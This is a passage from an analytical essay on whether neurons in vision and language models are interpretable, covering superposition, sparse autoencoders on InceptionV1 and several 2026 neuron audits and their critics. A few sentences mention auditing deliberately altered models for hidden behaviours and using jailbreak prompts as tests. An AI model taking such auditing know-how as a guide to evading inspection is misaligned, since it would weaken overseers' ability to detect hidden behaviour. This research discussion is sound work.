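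The third test works because superposition favours combining things that rarely appear together, while growth should favour adding things that are close to each other in the data. Dogs in flower fields are close to flowers in the data, so they are a natural extension of flowers, but combining the two would be a poor way to avoid interference.

For the last test, suppose 1,000 features share 500 neurons in random pairs. If a second network also pairs them at random, each original pair has a 1 in 999 chance of recurring, so we would expect about 0.5 of the 500 pairs to recur. If 50 did, purely random pairing would be very unlikely. But pairing under superposition need not be random, because both networks might avoid pairing features that often occur together. Researchers would also have to check whether the features in each recurring pair are related.

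### Whether a long enough chain could excuse any mixture

A more basic objection is that finding a chain of links between two things proves little, because someone can connect almost any two things with enough steps. If each concept has ten related concepts, a chain of three links can reach up to 1,000 concepts, and a chain of five up to 100,000. Rapeseed and broccoli can be linked in one step, without yellow objects or dogs, because they belong to the same plant family.

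*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* measures how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later parts of the network, then describes that effect with a small set of text labels. It reports that neurons correspond to several, "often unrelated" concepts, such as ships and cars. Someone who expects coarse categories might call a neuron for ships and cars a vehicle detector. Both readings fit the example, but the combinations had practical consequences, since the study also used them to mass-produce misleading images.

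Researchers can make a proposed chain more testable by requiring each intermediate pattern to activate the neuron at some point in training. If no yellow object other than rapeseed ever activated the flower neuron, the step through yellow objects would be only an explanation made up after the fact. Researchers could also write down the next steps they expect before looking at more examples.

Another safeguard is to compare real neurons with artificial mixtures. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, use a related approach. Their index measures whether the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron fall into distinct groups:

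index = S × Q × D

S measures how clearly the groups separate, Q measures how well they match labelled categories, and D measures how different their meanings are according to CLIP. The researchers calibrate each part against the value expected by chance. The index can't distinguish recursive generalization from superposition, because both can leave a neuron with distinct groups. For example, rapeseed and broccoli would look like separate groups under either explanation.

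The same kind of comparison would work for chains. Researchers could make artificial pairs by taking one theme from each of two different neurons, then ask a judge to find a connection in both real and artificial pairs without revealing which are which. If the judge found a convincing chain for 85% of real pairs, that would mean very little if it also found one for 80% of artificial pairs, but it would be hard to dismiss as imagination if the artificial figure were 20%. In their companion paper on language models, Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline for a similar purpose.

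### Curve detectors missing from the neurons

Some of the best evidence against relying on neurons alone comes from InceptionV1's readable early layers. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers the OpenAI team had catalogued. The autoencoder for layer 3b learned eight times as many features as there were neurons in its input. Gorton used drawn curves to compare the learned features with the original curve detectors. Some features closely matched those detectors, and others responded to curves that fell in the gaps between them.

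The autoencoders also split several mixed neurons into separate features. Neuron 44 in the second convolutional layer had been too confusing to classify in the original catalogue. Gorton found that it contributed to features for brightness changes at various orientations, colour contrasts and complex edges. Another neuron, 3b:376, responded to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder seemed to split it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

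The clearest case is 3b:359, one of the double curve detectors. Gorton's autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty for using features. As the penalty increased, the combined feature's maximum activation fell and the single-curve features' maximum activations rose.

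This supports the idea that the network separates the two curves, but the penalty could also have produced the result. Suppose one curve activates 3b:359 together with neuron A, and the other activates it together with neuron B. The autoencoder incurs a smaller penalty if it represents each case with its own feature than if it uses a shared feature plus A or B. A stronger penalty would therefore favour the split even if later layers used 3b:359 as a detector for both curves. Looking at how the next layer combines these neurons would be a better test.

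Neuron 3b:359 is still difficult for Cammarata's explanation. A curve detector that simply became broader should respond to neighbouring orientations, as the merged neuron did in the ten-neuron experiment. Instead, 3b:359 responds to two separate orientations and not mainly to those between them. This is closer to what superposition predicts, since two very different curves may rarely occur at the same place. But both are curves, so the neuron isn't mixing unrelated things. It might also detect a shape that contains both curves, which someone could check by drawing them together.

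Gorton called the work a very early report and did not try to show systematically that its examples were typical. The autoencoder for 3b also covered only the branch with 5×5 convolutions. In later experiments on the whole layer, even the most concentrated features, which included curve detectors, had only about 80% of their positive weight in that branch, and many features were spread more widely. Gorton concluded that superposition across branches was much more important than expected, so the original features could still be incomplete.

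Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this approach to layers 4a to 4e. In every layer, he found examples of specialised features in the 5×5 branch and one of the 1×1 branches. This suggests autoencoders can find some order in the middle of the network too, although it doesn't show that the neurons there can't be understood.

The essay replies to work of this kind that extracted features can be less specific than the neurons they came from. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found autoencoder features several times broader than the original neurons, and suggests that features credited to superposition may be artefacts of the method. Some of Gorton's results are compatible with the claim about breadth. The general boundary feature, for example, is broader than neuron 3b:376, which responds preferentially to fur. But Gorton's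 features for single curves are narrower than the double curve detector, so extracted features aren't always broader.

Breadth also depends on how many features the autoencoder may use and how strongly training penalises them. An autoencoder with only a few features has to make each one cover more, just as a small network does. A fair comparison would vary both settings and measure how many different inputs activate each neuron and feature. Even if most features were broader, this wouldn't account for the missing curve detectors, because those features responded to drawn curves at orientations that none of the known single-curve neurons covered well.

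## Tests on language models and the dispute over what they show

The worst scores for single neurons came from language models, including the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL. Even a complete explanation of InceptionV1 wouldn't show that the neurons in a current language model are readable. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, Anthropic and elsewhere published direct tests of whether neurons in open models are readable. They used different definitions of a readable neuron, and critics disagreed about how much the results show.

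### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For the October essay, Cammarata and his colleagues examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By their preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the other 2–4%.

These groups add up to about 100%, so almost no poles can have two clear but unrelated jobs. If the model packed unrelated features together, we would expect many poles like that. So the audit supports Cammarata's account if his team judged correctly which jobs are related.

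He warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. With a low cutoff, for instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also counts as responding to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

No single cutoff suits every neuron. Suppose a researcher looks at the top 1% of each neuron's activations over all tokens. If a neuron responds strongly to one token in 10,000, only one in 100 of those examples will be a strong activation and the neuron will look messy, whereas all the examples will be strong for a neuron that responds strongly to one token in 50. Cammarata is therefore somewhat against standardising the cutoff, which is reasonable but makes his percentages harder for others to reproduce.

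The tools can also make a neuron appear to have more functions than it does. The *Titanic* neuron was often active because the next word was "boat", but its functions appeared unrelated because the tool used only the preceding text. Cammarata examined small samples of neurons more closely and found that, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. This figure is higher, but the standard is easier to meet, since a neuron with several related functions would also pass.

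Cammarata gave a number because early reviewers wanted one, and he describes it as a rough indication. He reports similar results in other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

### Why each sign of a neuron counts separately

InceptionV1's neurons affect later layers only through positive activations. Most recent language models use gated neurons, which can output large numbers of either sign. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums, g and u, of the running total that the model carries from layer to layer:

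activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative, with a shallow dip below zero in between. So g works as a gate that decides whether the neuron does much at all, and u decides the sign. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector, w, to the running total:

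| g | u | Activation | Effect on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 | Adds 7.9 × w |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 | Subtracts 7.9 × w |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 | Subtracts 0.5 × w |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Adds 0.5 × w |

In the first two rows, the gate is open and the neuron pushes the model in opposite directions. Different texts produce these two cases, so someone who mixed the examples together might see no pattern, even though the neuron has a clear function in each case.

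Judging the poles separately is therefore sensible, but a figure of 90% for poles does not mean 90% for neurons. If each pole had a 90% chance of having one main job, independently of the other, both poles would have a main job in 81% of neurons. Some neurons use mainly one pole, which would bring the share closer to 90%.

Counting readable poles would not rule out one kind of superposition. The simplest arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition* stored two unrelated features in one dimension by giving them opposite signs. A gated neuron could do the same, with one feature at each pole, and the audit would count two readable poles. To rule this out, researchers would also have to show that the features at a neuron's two poles are usually related.

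### Removing weak activations

On 10 November, Tigges and colleagues published more detailed tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of the groups of neurons called experts. Another group, the shared expert, processes every token. Models without this division are called dense.

The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs. In each layer, the experts chosen for a given token have 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

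This result is useful because weak activations are the hardest to interpret, as the curve detectors showed. It is also evidence against one kind of superposition. If the model stored a feature as a small extra activation on many neurons, like the car spread over 16 dog neurons, setting weak activations to zero would erase it. But superposition that uses a few strongly active neurons per feature would survive, and superposition works best when few neurons are active. The test does not show whether the 320 neurons have meanings a person could understand.

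A small average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where g and u are both below zero. These activations are small, like the one in the last row of the table above, so a rule that keeps only the strongest would usually discard them.

### Finding a neuron's functions from its circuits

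Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron by its circuits. They trace, across many contexts, which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group similar connections into what they call modes.

A neuron might respond to the word "bat" in texts about baseball and texts about caves. It has two modes if neurons for sport activate it in one case and neurons for animals in the other, and different later neurons use its output. It has one mode if the same spelling neuron activates it both times and the same later neurons use its output, even though the texts are about different things.

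Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. The others had a few modes that the researchers could describe. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The pairing may not be arbitrary, since Colorado has tornadoes and the two words look alike, but either explanation would be easy to invent afterwards.

The researchers weight each mode by its effect on the model, so a rare mode counts for little. That makes sense for describing what a neuron usually does, but it is less reassuring for anyone looking for rare, harmful behaviour, which might depend on the modes that count least.

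Tigges and colleagues also apply their method to random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. This is a good control because a method that groups contexts might find a neat set of modes in almost anything. But their main figures describe only neurons, and a high share of neurons with one mode would be impressive only if random directions did clearly worse. They also trace two circuits in which the model separates a neuron's different meanings. A neuron with two meanings is less of a problem if other neurons reliably indicate which one applies.

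### Predicting activations from a description

Having found the modes, the researchers used AI agents to run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. They then tested the descriptions in ways that resemble the tests on GPT-2:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Another model reads the description and predicts whether a passage will activate the neuron | 95% accuracy when the alternative is random text |
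| A model simulates the neuron's strong activations token by token | Restores 73% of the damage that it is possible to restore after removing the neuron |
| A model writes new text to fit the description | Activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% is the easiest of these figures to overrate, because random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates a neuron. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but its description says "US states". If the test uses 50 passages about Colorado and 50 random ones, perhaps one random passage mentions another state. The wrong description would then score 99%. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would expose the mistake, as in the test Huang and colleagues ran on GPT-2.

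The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because it requires the right activation on each token and measures the effect on the model's predictions. But the 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible replacement can undo. For example, if removing the neuron does 10 units of damage and the best possible replacement undoes 8, the simulation undoes 5.8, or 58% of the total. The figure also covers only strong activations, so it can't be compared directly with the GPT-2 scores, which also covered random passages.

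Writing new text serves the same purpose as drawing curves did for InceptionV1, and is just as unlikely to reveal a second cause that the description omits.

### Judging neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, judged neurons mainly by their output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so they could study what that vector means regardless of which text activates the neuron.

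They read the vector with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the output, then averages that effect over many positions in many texts. Roughly, it shows which words a vector makes more likely.

Their clearest example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. It does this with its negative pole, by subtracting w. The two topics have nothing else obvious in common, and an automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't reveal the connection.

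Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the median neuron. Much of the difference could come from looking at outputs instead of inputs, since the John neuron would still look polysemantic to someone who read only the texts that activate it.

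It is debatable whether "John" is one concept, since the apostle and the software share only a name. The neuron could count as a neuron for one word or for two unrelated Johns. Under Goodfire's method it might have two modes, because different earlier neurons could drive it in each case. The single label is enough for a researcher studying the neuron's effect on the next word, but someone tracing a connection into the neuron from a detector for religious texts would still face the ambiguity that Olah and colleagues described in 2020.

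The J-lens can also miss effects. Ayonrinde and Lindsey write that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. If a vector raises the score for "John" by 2, 3 and 4 at three positions, but a noisy fourth position gives −40, the average is −7.75 and the lens hides the effect seen at the other three. Their improved version groups similar positions and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Noise like this could hide a neuron's second concept, so the 1% figure may be too low.

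Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons researchers had for giving up on neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for things related to the fact. This fits the warning from Gurnee and colleagues that a concept spread over several neurons need not be in superposition.

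Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's vector to the running total steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. A neuron can pass these practical tests whether or not people agree that it has exactly one meaning.

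### How many neurons a model needs per token

The 2.9% loss figure comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed each model a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep per token.

In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up:

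| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, almost as many as GPT-2 XL has in total. Labelling them may be manageable, because agents can write the labels and the labels can be reused for other tokens. Explaining how that many labelled neurons combine to produce one word would still be very hard.

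The increase may be slightly exaggerated because larger models usually start with a lower loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. The standard is therefore stricter for larger models, though this seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold increase.

inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's own figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they left the shared expert untouched. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. That figure fits a shared expert of 512 neurons:

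(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit. Goodfire's conclusion that most activations are dispensable still holds, but the 7.8% figure overstates how sparse the model is.

The group also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, even an unselective neuron there will have top examples that are all code. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. They haven't yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Sorting by a router also can't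 explain the results of the audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

The title *LLMs are not already clean* is a stronger claim than these results support. The results concern how many neurons a model needs, and each of those neurons could still be perfectly readable. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

### Superposition between the layers

Linsefors expects superposition in the running total rather than in the neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary there. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons add their vectors to a running total of only 1,600 numbers, which is 192 neurons for each number. If most of those neurons add something different, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Readable neurons would therefore make superposition in the running total more likely.

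Linsefors gives two further reasons for not expecting it in the neurons. Correcting the errors it would cause is probably not worth the effort, and a method called VPD, which splits a model's weights into working parts, found fewer active parts than there are neurons. If that count is right, there are no more features than neurons to store them. But the count depends on VPD finding every part, and Goodfire developed that method too. She presents this as her current belief about models that are well trained and close to full capacity.

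Superposition between layers would cause trouble for anyone who reads weights the way the Circuits team did. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even a perfect list of features would not solve this. In a language model, an earlier neuron affects a later one through the running total, and the strength of the connection is:

connection = r · w

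Here w is the vector that the earlier neuron adds to the running total, and r is the list of weights with which the later neuron reads that total. Suppose w is (1, 0). A related later neuron with r = (1, 0) has a connection of 1, as it should. An unrelated neuron with r = (0.6, 0.8) has a connection of 0.6, because there isn't room to make every direction perpendicular. If the earlier neuron and the unrelated one are never active in the same text, this overlap doesn't harm the model, but a researcher looking at the weights would see a strong link.

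Turner and colleagues call such links interference weights, and report that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. They also state that neurons are polysemantic. Three months later, Shone and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, argued that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron can take part in different computations in different contexts while adding the same readable vector each time.

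*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still uses the older explanation, attributing neurons with apparently unrelated meanings to superposition and citing *Toy Models of Superposition*. It also sets a stricter standard for a readable neuron than Cammarata does. A neuron for the word "blue" should be strongly active on that word, stay close to zero everywhere else, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes it. The *Titanic* neuron would probably fail the second condition because it responds weakly to other voyages.

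### Texts outside the tests

Tigges and colleagues avoid interference weights by tracing which connections a model uses on actual text, but their explanations then cover only the kinds of text they tried. This is testingthewaters's main objection to Goodfire's results. testingthewaters argues that the choice of prompts and documents is paramount because a theory is most useful when it predicts behaviour in new situations.

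The post lists kinds of text on which the descriptions might fail. Some contain invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as a list of observations from a random process. Others are gibberish, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, the documents companies use to shape a model's character, and prompts written to get around its safety training. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

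The "interpretability illusion" that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT is a reason to question how far the finding of readable neurons extends. Goodfire's use of newly written text partly answers this concern, but a model writing from a description will mostly produce text that fits that description. A better test would be to predict a neuron's activations on a set of jailbreak prompts before running the model on them.

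### What the best-known critics dispute

The most prominent objections came in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their results. Christopher Potts said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. That was a fair complaint about the claim that neurons are readable, since the essay's language-model figures were preliminary, but it is weaker now that two groups have published tests. Potts has also criticised the assumptions behind the rival method, sparse autoencoders.

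Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, because the company exists to advance and apply interpretability, according to its *intentional design*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

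Potts also said that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, a view closer to that of Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. It isn't clear how anyone would measure 0.01%, but the figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%. A model with a million neurons has up to a trillion connections between pairs, so someone could label nearly every neuron and still understand only a tiny fraction of how they work together.

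Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, called the Goodfire work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. He had co-written the 2023 study that found neurons for French text and Go code, so he would already have known that language models can contain readable neurons. Arora and colleagues had also built a method for tracing circuits through neurons before the Goodfire work. Nanda's objection concerns how much the Goodfire results change what researchers can do, so it is compatible with the results being correct.

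Cammarata accepted part of this. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap's experiments on facts suggest that they matter a good deal. To remove a fact from a model, someone would usually have to change many neurons together, and a correct label for each one wouldn't be enough to predict what else the model would lose.
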